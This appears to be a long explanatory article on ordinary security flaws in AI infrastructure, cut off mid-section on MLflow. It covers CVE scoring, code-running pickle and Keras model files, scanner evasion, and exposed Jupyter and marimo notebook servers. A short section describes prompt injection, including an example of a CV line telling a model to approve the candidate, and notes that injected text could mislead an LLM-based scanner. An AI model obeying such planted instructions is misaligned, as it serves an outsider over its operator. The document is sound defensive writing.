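# Conventional software vulnerabilities in agent frameworks and AI development tools

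## The software behind AI systems and the ordinary flaws found in it

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and it does nothing until other software loads it, feeds it data and passes on its output. Most of that software is conventional: web servers, file parsers, job queues, databases and the code that joins them. It has the same kinds of security flaws that such software has had for decades. Someone who exploits one can often steal the weights or data, or take control of the computers, without having to trick the model.

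There is a lot of this software, and much of it is new. For *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 reusable AI infrastructure projects from GitHub. More than half (373) were for agent orchestration, which means connecting a language model to tools and memory and running the resulting steps. Another 149 served models to users, 75 handled data and retrieval, and 63 did evaluation and monitoring. Developers started 124 of the projects in 2023, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a paper on security testing of such systems, adds that many operators run this software outside hardened production environments.

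### From notebook to deployed agent

A lab's work on a language model often starts in a notebook, a web page where a researcher types code and reads the results underneath. The notebook server behind the page (Jupyter is the best known) runs whatever the researcher types, usually on a machine that also holds datasets and the researcher's access keys. The researcher loads models and datasets into the notebook from files, many of them downloaded from public hubs such as Hugging Face. These files hold weights and training data, but some formats also hold instructions for rebuilding program objects, so opening a file can run code.

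An experiment tracker stores the settings and results of each training run, often with saved copies of the model, and it also tends to hold credentials. A cluster scheduler such as Slurm or Ray divides the training jobs among many machines. An intruder who breaks into a scheduler mainly gains computing power, because schedulers are built to start programs on other computers.

An inference server is software that loads the finished model's weights and answers requests, and vLLM is a widely used open-source example. The server keeps the weights in memory, handles users' prompts and replies, and has access to expensive graphics processors (GPUs). An agent framework connects the model to email, files, databases or a command line, and needs a key or password for each. Some organisations add a gateway that routes requests to several model providers and holds the keys for all of them.

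Developers install code from package registries. PyPI is the public registry for Python, and companies run private ones with products such as JFrog's Artifactory. The notebook, the scheduler and the inference server all run code that came from a registry, so anyone who can alter its packages may reach all of them, even if the registry holds no model weights.

### Six classes of flaw

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components. It found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models. The most common label was code injection, with 24 occurrences, followed by unsafe deserialisation with 22. Two overlapping labels for command injection appeared 22 and 19 times, path traversal appeared 18 times, and SQL injection 11. The ranking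 is rough because the sample came from a keyword search, and 35 of the advisories concerned packages unrelated to language models.

*Command injection* occurs when a program puts text that somebody supplied into an operating system command, and the system runs the supplied text as a further command. *Code injection* is the same mistake, except that the supplied text runs as program code. It is as if a florist copied card messages onto the order sheet, a customer wrote "and add two dozen roses" as the message, and the shop added the roses.

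*SQL injection*, named after the language that most databases use for queries, happens when text that should only have been a search term changes the query itself. It is like a library clerk being handed a request slip that says "and everyone's borrowing records" after the book title, and fetching both.

*Unsafe deserialisation* can occur when a program rebuilds objects from stored bytes. In some formats, notably Python's own pickle, the bytes can include instructions that make the program run code as it rebuilds the objects. The program follows these instructions without first checking whether they are harmful.

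A program with a *path traversal* flaw can open files outside the folder it is supposed to expose, because it doesn't check where a supplied file name leads. *Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) lets an outsider make a server send network requests of their choosing, including to internal systems that the outsider can't reach directly.

*Missing authentication* is the simplest of the six flaws. The software performs a sensitive action without checking who requested it. Much AI tooling was first used on private networks, where it seemed safe to assume that only trusted people could reach it.

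These flaws recur partly because developers keep rebuilding the same functions. Dong and colleagues gathered 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and looked for mechanisms that recurred across projects. SSRF through a web address supplied by an outsider accounted for 11 vulnerabilities in seven projects, and deserialisation during model loading accounted for nine in five. They also counted 13 access-control bypasses in four projects, and 16 vulnerabilities, also in four projects, that let requests exhaust a model server's resources. All 251 came from 18 projects, so the figures partly reflect where researchers have looked and are poor evidence of which tools are safest. The recurrence is still good evidence that a flaw in one tool is a reason to check similar tools.

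### Vulnerability, misconfiguration or feature

A notebook server is designed to run code. If an operator turns off its password and connects it to the open internet, that is a misconfiguration, because the software works as written and the operator has removed the protection. A vulnerability is an error in the product itself, such as a login page that a visitor can skip.

An operator's mistake can cause the same loss as a flaw in the software. *Securing the AI Agent* gives two examples. When an operator leaves an inference server without authentication, strangers can use up its GPU time and steal or poison its models. When a web server accidentally serves a configuration file, it can disclose the keys an organisation uses with its model providers. The CVE Program, which keeps the international list of disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier, its CVE number, generally leaves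 out operators' mistakes.

Deciding what counts as a vulnerability takes some judgement. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Insecure default settings should normally count, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to those settings should not. The rules leave open whether to count defaults that are insecure but consistently documented and widely known, and a good deal of AI tooling has such defaults.

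CVE numbering has a separate rule for features that run code by design. If a function can be used safely but a product uses it unsafely, that product gets the CVE number. If the function has no safe use, a single number covers every product that relies on it. Pickle is safe enough with data from a trusted source, so the numbers go to programs that open untrusted pickle data, not to pickle itself.

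The rules also advise against assigning identification numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A lab's in-house scheduler or evaluation software can therefore have serious flaws that no public count includes.

### How a flaw gets a number and a score

Someone who finds a flaw reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation allowed to assign CVE numbers. This is often the product's maker, which gets the first opportunity to assign one. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a higher body in the programme. The authority reserves a number and later publishes a record naming the affected product and the type of flaw. It may not accept or refuse a case solely because the product involves AI.

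The CVE Program's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026) is a typical record. It describes a flaw that could cause Artifactory, the private package registry, to write files from an uploaded archive outside their intended location. JFrog reserved the number CVE-2026-65921 on July 23, 2026 and published the record four days later. The record lists fixed versions for each affected release line, gives a severity score of 8.8 and credits a researcher at OpenAI.

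That score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to the US non-profit FIRST. Version 3.1 has two main terms. *Exploitability* combines where an attacker can strike from, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another person must do something. *Impact* combines the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each answer has a fixed numerical value. When the damage stays within one security boundary, the formulas are:

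Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The base score is their sum, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a flaw in vLLM, which accepted pickle data over unsecured network connections through an optional component called Mooncake. Anyone who could reach those connections could run code on the server. OSV gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8, and its ratings match those of the Artifactory flaw on every scoring criterion except the privileges required.

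| | vLLM flaw | Artifactory flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | Low (0.62) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| C, I and A | High (0.56 each) | High (0.56 each) |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Sum | 9.76 | 8.71 |
| Base score | 9.8, Critical | 8.8, High |

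The impact term is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87, for both. Because exploiting the Artifactory flaw requires an ordinary user account, its score is about one point lower, which makes it High rather than Critical (9.0 or above). How much protection this requirement gives depends on who has accounts. In a lab where every employee and many automated jobs can log in to the registry, the "low privileges" requirement excludes outsiders but few others.

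Two competent scorers can also disagree about the same flaw. The official record for the vLLM flaw, the CVE Program's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), lists a score of 10.0. GitHub, which assigned the number, judged that the damage could spread to systems beyond vLLM's security boundary. That judgment changes the impact formula and multiplies the sum of the impact and exploitability scores by 1.08, which raises the total above the 10.0 cap.

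The larger problem is that a base score leaves out the details of each installation. FIRST tells scorers to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, so the vLLM flaw gets a 9.8 even though installations without Mooncake are not vulnerable. The "Network" rating covers services that attackers can reach only from inside a company's own network as well as those on the open internet. The score also does not reflect what the machine holds, so a vLLM server with a student's test model gets the same base score as one with a lab's unreleased weights.

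CVSS lets an organisation adjust the score to its own environment, but in this case the adjustment mostly lowers it. The student can get a lower score by marking the test server as unimportant. Declaring confidentiality critical would not raise the lab's score, because the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated High already, which puts the impact term at its maximum.

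Independent checks on these scores have become rarer. The US standards agency NIST used to add its own severity score to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. After CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely do this when the organization that assigned the CVE number had already supplied a score. It now prioritizes flaws with known exploitation, software that the federal government uses, and a defined class of critical software. A flaw in an AI tool outside those groups may therefore have only the score that the tool's maker gave it.

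### Known exploitation and the order of patching

A severity score also does not show whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Defenders can check this in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, maintained by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy such as an update. Exploitation includes failed attacks, even those against a decoy machine, but not scanning or a researcher's published demonstration.

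Because of the first condition, an AI tool's absence from the KEV catalog is weak evidence that it is safe. Attackers may be stealing data from unprotected notebook servers every day, but if the cause is a misconfiguration, it gets no CVE number and therefore no KEV entry.

Federal patching rules now combine several of these signals. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that ranks flaws by whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must adopt the new timetable by December 7, 2026. They will then have three days to fix a flaw that rates worst on all four factors. The law firm Wiley calls this deadline so aggressive that it is nearly unrealistic in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

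The directive's criteria distinguish the two example flaws differently than CVSS does. On the day each record came out, CISA noted no exploitation of the flaw and rated its technical impact as total. It judged that attackers could automate the vLLM exploit but not the Artifactory one. Each operator has to determine its own exposure, which is the factor most likely to differ between two labs running the same software.

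### Where prompt injection differs

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as instructions even though they did not come from its operator. It resembles the injection flaws above. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate would be a prompt injection.

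Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the supplied values to the database separately, so that the database never reads a value as part of the query. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. For that reason, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the NCSC believes that developers may never fully remove prompt injection and should design systems to limit the damage. Operators can fix the vLLM vulnerability by installing version 0.8.5, but no comparable update exists for prompt injection.

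In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides agent systems into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a prompt filter will not detect a stranger connecting directly to an open port on the inference server.

An attacker can use prompt injection to reach an ordinary code flaw when an agent framework passes a model's output to a command line, code interpreter or database without checking it. Shifat and colleagues closely read 100 of the advisories in their study and found prompt injection involved in 18, mostly alongside conventional injection weaknesses. Advisories have a field for the coding error but none for the model's part in reaching it, so readers cannot tell from published counts of code and command injection how many of those flaws an attacker could trigger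 just by writing something for a model to read.

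## Model and dataset files that run code when opened

An attacker can get into a lab's network by publishing a malicious model that someone there downloads. Such a model is easy to hide on a large public hub like Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Most of the danger comes from pickle, a Python format for saving objects, because loading a pickle file can run code.

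### What a pickle file stores

A model in a computer's memory is a Python object made of layers, each with its own settings and arrays of numbers, including its weights. Pickle saves this object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python follows these instructions and returns the rebuilt object (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*).

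Most of the instructions in a pickle file do harmless things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. A few can import a function from any library installed on the computer and call it with values from the file. Ordinary models need this ability because, for example, a library might have its own function for turning stored weights into an array, which the loader has to call. An attacker can name a different function instead, such as one that passes commands to the operating system.

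The file contains the function's name but not its code, so a malicious model can do harm using only software the victim has already installed. The function runs during loading, before anyone has asked the model a question, and has the same access to files and keys as the person who opened the file.

The documentation for Python's *pickle* module states that the module is not secure and warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." The documentation for Python 3.1 already had a similar warning. The developers suggest using JSON, a plain text format, for untrusted data and signing pickle files to reveal tampering. A signature is little help with a stranger's model, however, because the stranger may be the attacker.

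PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, saves files with pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the saved file is a ZIP archive that normally keeps the arrays of numbers in a separate folder from the pickle data, which describes how they fit together. The pickle data, the part that can run code, is therefore usually a small fraction of the file. PyTorch's *Security Policy* still tells users to think of the whole model as a program, and to treat running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code.

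### How common pickle and malicious models are

Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that each had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle model. People downloaded the repositories with pickle models 2.1 billion times a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. That figure overstates how often anyone opened a pickle file, because 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered the model in safetensors, a safer format.

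*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share, with pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two percentages don't measure a year-on-year fall, because the earlier study included old repositories and *DITTO* did not. Together they suggest that new projects have largely moved away from pickle, while many older models that people still rely on have not. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle.

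Malicious models are a small share of what the hubs host. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, cite research that found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts on Hugging Face in three months. Kellas and colleagues report that malicious models found there, almost all of which used pickle, have collected details about the victim's computer, stolen credentials and given attackers remote control of it.

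By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 Hugging Face models. Many such warnings are false. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious in any of them.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

In November 2022, PyTorch's developers added a safer, restricted loader for pickle files, which users turn on with a setting named `weights_only`. It replaces Python's pickle interpreter with one that can import only a short list of functions and classes, enough to rebuild arrays of numbers and a few simple types.

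The setting was off by default for more than two years, until PyTorch 2.6 turned it on by default in January 2025. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change* and cited an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large training runs, partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Because the attacker was an insider, a lab that distrusted only files from public hubs would not have been protected.

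The restricted loader was later found to have a serious flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a malicious file could run commands on PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restriction turned on. GitHub gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3. Version 2.6 fixed it and made restricted loading the default. The flaw most misled careful users of older versions who had turned the setting on themselves. The researcher who reported it made this point in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, noting that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe.

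A second flaw followed in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a malicious checkpoint that could corrupt the restricted loader's memory and potentially run code. A list of permitted functions does not protect against this, because the fault is in how the loader handles data. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. PyTorch's developers now claim less for the setting. They say it narrows the opportunities for attack but does not prevent a file from crashing or overloading the program, and may still allow memory corruption.

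The restricted loader also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would reject. Some library developers respond by turning the restriction off in their own code. The language-processing library Flair did this, so anyone who loads a Flair model gets the unrestricted loader without choosing it, even on a recent version of PyTorch. An administrator can guard against this with an environment variable, a setting outside the program, that forces every PyTorch load on a machine to use restricted mode. Models like Flair's will then fail to open until someone reviews and approves the functions they need.

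### Keras and the limits of JSON

The current file format of Keras, another popular library for building neural networks, is a ZIP archive in which a JSON file describes the model's layers. One kind, the Lambda layer, can include a developer's own Python code. Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that blocks such code from loading.

Digregorio and colleagues found several ways around safe mode. First, they showed that the JSON file could name an ordinary Python function in place of a layer, and Keras would import and run it (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 limited imports to a set of trusted modules, most of them part of Keras itself. The researchers then found that an attack could work using only Keras's own functions, including one that turned safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906). A researcher at JFrog independently reported a related attack that let a model download files (CVE-2025-8747). Keras's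 developers responded by checking the type of each imported object and blocking some of the library's internal functions.

The third problem was that Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without warning, when a user opened a file in its older HDF5 format (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team declined to treat this as a flaw and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

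More gaps appeared in 2026:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes how a Keras file could bring in a second model, in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, that ran code when someone used it. TensorFlow's developers themselves describe SavedModel as insecure for untrusted models. The security company Aikido (2026) lists Keras 3.13.2 as the fixed version.
- In Keras 3.14.0, some functions treated a safe mode setting that nobody had chosen as if a user had turned it off, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481*.
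- In Keras 3.15.0, one component opened PyTorch pickle data with the restricted loader turned off, unless the surrounding program had already turned on Keras's safe mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records this one.

The last two affect programs that rebuild individual layers, not the usual function for loading a whole model, so they affect fewer people than their descriptions might suggest. Still, Google's security team appears to have been right that relying on safe mode alone is unwise.

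Loading a model can run code even when the file is JSON, a format that Python's developers recommend because a JSON file cannot run anything itself. Keras reads names from the file, finds the matching Python objects and uses them to build the model, much as pickle's interpreter does. Digregorio and colleagues found two similar mistakes in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Skops asks users to approve any unfamiliar types in a file before loading them, but the names it checked did not always match the functions it then used, so a user could approve something harmless and run something else. Skops 0.12.0 fixed both mistakes.

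### How well scanners work

Scanners try to detect malicious models before anyone loads them. Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without executing them and check the names of the functions it would import against a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. Hugging Face runs one such scanner, PickleScan, on uploaded files, along with an antivirus program and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog.

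Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 715 files. Nine were demonstration attacks, and the rest were real models that the researchers had inspected and judged harmless.

| Scanner | Type of list | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 98.3% | 99.6% |

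Fickling flagged almost everything because its default list permits only a few of Python's built-in functions, and real models use functions from machine learning libraries. ModelScan raised few false alarms but failed to analyze almost a third of the files.

None of the three scanners could scan seven of the attack files, which were packaged so that PyTorch or another framework would find the pickle data inside them but a scanner would not. The other two files hid the name of the function they would call. ModelScan read both but missed the attacks.

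The false alarm rate depends heavily on which models a tester picks. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports that, on a different collection assembled by Kellas and colleagues, PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless files (about 6%) and missed five of the 84 files labelled malicious. Some of the missed files used dangerous functions that were not on PickleScan's list. Others reached such a function indirectly or hid one pickle file inside another.

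A scanner can also have bugs. The Hacker News reported that JFrog had found flaws in PickleScan that let a malicious model get past it. A scanner built for pickle may also not recognize an attack in another format. Digregorio and colleagues found that an attacker could distribute files exploiting the flaws they had discovered in Keras and Skops through Hugging Face without any of its scanners detecting them.

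A list of forbidden functions must cover every function, in every library a victim might have installed, that can do damage directly or by calling something else. Some functions don't belong on either a forbidden list or a permitted one. Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, is useful in attacks, but harmless image-recognition models from the popular YOLO family also need it. A scanner that forbids `getattr` will flag those models, and one that permits it may miss an attack.

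Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to keep model files from running harmful code when loaded. It analyzes the source code of a machine learning library to work out which functions its models need, then blocks all others during loading. It stopped all 84 files labelled malicious and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. An attacker could still try to combine the permitted functions in a harmful way, though this is harder than calling any function at will.

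DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, examines how a file uses each function. It simulates loading the file without running the risky steps, then gives a short record of those steps to a language model, which checks whether they fit the normal work of rebuilding a model. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO detected every malicious file in three runs and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. This is the best result of the three tools, but the same team built both DITTO and the benchmark. The record also includes text that the file's creator wrote, so an attacker might be able to mislead the language model with prompt injection.

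The third tool, ModelShield, monitors what a model does while it runs. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports no false alarms on the 252 harmless files, but the tool caught only 47 of the other 84. Of the 37 it missed, 23 did nothing malicious when they ran, two depended on a missing file, and one was not malicious at all. It is debatable whether those should count as detection failures, though a company deciding whether to admit a file would still want to know about code that did nothing during the test.

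### Safetensors and what it leaves open

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to avoid the problem altogether. A safetensors file starts with a JSON header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and can also include text notes. The rest of the file is the arrays' numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so nobody has to draw up a list of dangerous functions to block. A program that reads the file only has to check that the sizes and positions are valid and copy the numbers into memory.

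The software that reads the file can still have bugs, but its job is small and fixed, so outsiders can examine it thoroughly. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have reviewed safetensors. PyTorch's *Security Policy* ranks safetensors as the safest option and the most limited in what it can store. No file format can prevent harm from the model's weights themselves, for instance if someone has trained the model to write insecure code.

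The main gap in weights-only formats is that weights are useless without code that defines the model's layers. For common designs, that code comes from a library the developer already has, but for unusual ones it often comes from the stranger who supplied the weights. Digregorio and colleagues point out that these formats therefore shift the problem of trust to the code rather than removing it. PyTorch Hub, for example, downloads model code from GitHub and runs it. Until recently, it could do so for an unfamiliar repository with only a warning. The release notes in PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* describe a new default that asks the user to confirm first. Users can now decline, but most can't judge whether a stranger's code is safe.

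Configuration files are another risk. A repository usually includes one that specifies the model's design and settings. If the loading software imports whatever the configuration specifies, as Keras did, a malicious configuration can run code even if the weights are safe.

A program that converts an old pickle model to safetensors generally has to open the pickle file first, which can run any code inside it. In February 2024, The Hacker News reported that researchers had found a way to compromise Hugging Face's conversion service. An attacker who controls such a service could tamper with other people's models, and the converted files would be in a format that people rightly regard as safe to open. Anyone running a converter should therefore isolate it and use a fresh environment for each model.

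Even after a successful conversion, the owner often leaves the pickle version in the repository for users with older software. Someone who downloads the whole repository gets both versions, and the conversion doesn't protect them if their program loads the pickle.

### Datasets

A dataset can run code in several of the same ways as a model, often on a server rather than on a user's own computer. Hubs automatically open new uploads to check them and create previews, and labs have similar systems for cleaning and converting training data. An attacker may only need to upload a file and wait for one of these systems to process it.

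The most direct way for a dataset to run code is through a loader script, a Python program included with some datasets that downloads the raw files, unpacks them and arranges them into rows. This is convenient for messy data, but anyone who loads the dataset runs its author's code. The safe alternative is to publish the finished rows in a plain table format and have the hub refuse to run scripts.

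Templates are a less obvious way for a dataset to run code. A configuration file might include a sentence with blanks for values from each row, such as a question and its answer. Many template languages can also evaluate small expressions, and some of those expressions can access the rest of the program. If a server treats text from a dataset's author as a template without restricting what it can do, the author may be able to run code on the server. This is template injection, a form of the code injection described earlier. The fix is to fill in the blanks as plain text or to use a template system that can access only the values it receives.

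Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the start of a July intrusion to a malicious dataset that combined a loader script with template injection.

Binary files bring a third kind of risk. Images, video, audio and compressed archives have complicated formats, and much of the software that reads them is written in languages such as C, where a malformed file can corrupt memory and sometimes run code. An archive can also exploit a path traversal flaw like the one in Artifactory. Some scientific data files contain pickled data. NumPy, the standard Python package for arrays, can pickle arbitrary Python objects to store them, so its loader has a restricted mode that refuses such files.

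Banning scripts and pickle would block the easiest of these attacks, but a server still has to parse whatever people upload. PyTorch's developers advise running untrusted models inside a container or virtual machine, and the same advice suits servers that process datasets. The isolation helps most when those servers hold no cloud credentials and cannot reach the internal network, because this limits what an attacker who runs code there can steal or attack next.

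## Notebook servers, experiment trackers and cluster schedulers

Notebook servers and cluster schedulers are designed to run whatever code their users send, so an intruder who can reach one may be able to run code without exploiting a bug. Experiment trackers mainly store results and models, but many installations let anyone on the network read and change them. The security of all these tools depends mostly on requiring a login and keeping outsiders off the network.

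In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a recurring pattern in which AI software ships with settings that assume a trusted network and leaves the operator to provide one. They argue that an open server is the predictable result if the operator doesn't. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a survey of about 320,000 AI services on the public internet, found that software meant for local use or development often exposed its internal functions without a login, while software meant for production exposed less.

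Attackers can also reach unprotected tools on an internal network. An intruder who breaks into one laptop or test server can connect to every such tool that the machine can reach. A web page written by an outsider can make a browser inside the network send requests to these tools.

### How a notebook server works

Jupyter users type code into a browser page, and a process called the kernel runs it and keeps its data in memory. A server passes messages between the page and the kernel, and loads and saves the notebook file on disk. Project Jupyter, which develops the software, explains that the browser, kernel and file cannot communicate without the server. Anyone who can give the server instructions can therefore run code and read or change files, normally with all the rights of the person who started the server.

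For this reason the server checks requests for an access token, a string that works like a password. According to Project Jupyter's *Security in the Jupyter notebook server*, version 4.3 of the notebook software introduced the token and turned it on by default. Earlier versions had no login unless the user set a password. Project Jupyter's *Security in the Jupyter Server* states that in current versions, a user who sets a password logs in with it instead of the token.

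The token can be part of the web address, so that a user can open a notebook by clicking a link. Anyone who has the link has full access to the server. A user might paste it into a chat, and copies can remain in the browser's history or in the logs of machines that relay the request. If the connection is unencrypted, anyone who can intercept the traffic can read the token. In the survey of 320,000 AI services, more than 40% used unencrypted connections, though that figure covers many kinds of software besides notebooks.

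The San Diego Supercomputer Center needed to secure notebooks on machines that many researchers share. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) calls a notebook "a backdoor into the user's account" from the standpoint of the center's policies. Encryption helps little if the browser cannot verify the server's certificate, because an impostor can pose as the notebook and collect the user's password. The center put a relay in front of the notebooks to encrypt the connection and require a token. Users still get a single link to paste into their browser, so they have to keep that link private.

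### Flaws in Jupyter

*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) found 62 changes that concerned security weaknesses among 40,962 code changes in 156 Jupyter repositories. The largest group, with 19 changes, dealt with protections that failed. Of these, 14 concerned cross-site request forgery, in which a web page from another site makes the user's browser send a request to the notebook server. The browser attaches the user's login automatically, so the server treats the request as genuine. The usual fix is to require a secret value that only the real notebook page has.

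Another 17 changes improved access control, often by adding a login where there had been none. One example is nbgitpuller, an add-on that copies files from a code repository into a user's notebook server. Its developers found that some of its functions worked without a login and made them all require one.

A malicious notebook can also harm someone who opens it without running any of its code. A notebook file can hold formatted text, images and saved results as well as code, and the browser displays them as soon as the file opens. If the software does not remove scripts from this content, a script can run in the page and send the server any instruction that the user could send. This attack is called cross-site scripting. Jiang and colleagues cite a flaw in JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface, that allowed it when someone opened a malicious notebook (CVE-2024-43805).

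Shared installations are harder to secure. JupyterHub gives each member of a team or class a separate notebook server. Project Jupyter's *Security Overview* explains that people who share access to a server can send each other web content, so sharing is unsuitable for users who do not trust each other unless the operator adds protection. For example, the operator can give each user's server its own web address, because browsers restrict what a script from one address can do at another.

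Jiang and colleagues also collected 60 CVE reports on Jupyter software from 2015 to 2024. Most of the high- and critical-severity reports concerned web flaws or access control, as the code changes did. The number of security reports that mentioned Jupyter notebooks doubled between 2023 and 2024, although greater attention from researchers could explain some of the rise. The count of 62 code changes is probably too low, because the search relied on developers' descriptions and would miss vaguely described fixes.

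Some of the changes made Jupyter less strict. One suppressed warnings about missing encryption on single-user servers. That is reasonable on a laptop, where encryption is awkward to set up and adds little, but it is dangerous if the user later moves the notebook to a cloud machine that outsiders can reach.

In 2022, an attacker encrypted Jupyter users' notebooks and demanded payment to restore them. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the first ransomware attack on Jupyter and attribute its success to misconfigured security settings, which no software update would have corrected.

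An unprotected notebook server is likely to be probed soon after it goes online. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran imitations of Jupyter, MLflow and several other AI tools on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes came within hours. The server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 internet addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. Many of the addresses belonged to companies and projects that routinely scan the whole internet. Because the totals combine all the imitation tools, they are better evidence of how quickly scanners find a new AI server than of how often anyone attacks a notebook.

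### Marimo's open terminal

Marimo is a Python notebook that is newer and much less popular than Jupyter. Like Jupyter, it can open a terminal in the browser for running operating system commands. An advisory of April 8, 2026 revealed that marimo did not check who was connecting to this terminal (CVE-2026-39987). Anyone who could reach the server could get a full command line with the same rights as marimo itself. According to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), marimo had a working login check on other connections of the same type, but the developers had left it off the terminal, the most powerful function. Version 0.23.0 fixed the flaw.

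Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up vulnerable marimo servers as decoys within hours of the advisory. Over the first 12 hours, 126 internet addresses probed them, but only one exploited the flaw. Its first attempt came less than ten hours after the advisory. In a later session, the attacker took under three minutes to copy a configuration file containing fake cloud keys and to search for SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to other machines. The attacker did not install any software, such as a cryptocurrency miner, so the keys seem to have been the goal.

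The flaw had no CVE number at that point, so a company that checked its software only against CVE lists would have missed it. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on April 23 (GCVE, 2026) and gave federal agencies until May 7 to fix it.

The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) describes a later attack in which an intruder found an Amazon cloud key on a marimo server. The key gave access to Amazon's service for storing passwords and other secrets, which held an SSH key for a bastion host, a machine used as the entrance to a private network. The intruder logged in to the bastion host eight seconds after opening a new connection to marimo.

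Those eight seconds came about six hours after the intruder first connected, judging by the published times. Over a nine-hour session, the intruder typed more than 850 commands and wrote the script that made the jump. An alert defender might have noticed the intrusion before the script was ready, but would have had no chance to react afterward. Giving notebook servers only keys that cannot access anything else is a more dependable protection.

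### MLflow and other experiment trackers

MLflow is an open-source experiment tracker with more than 60 million downloads a month. It also has a model registry, a catalog of finished models from which other systems can fetch the version they need. According to Protect AI, MLflow had no login by default in 2023. That year, Protect AI engineer Dan McInerney found a serious path traversal flaw in it (CVE-2023-1177).

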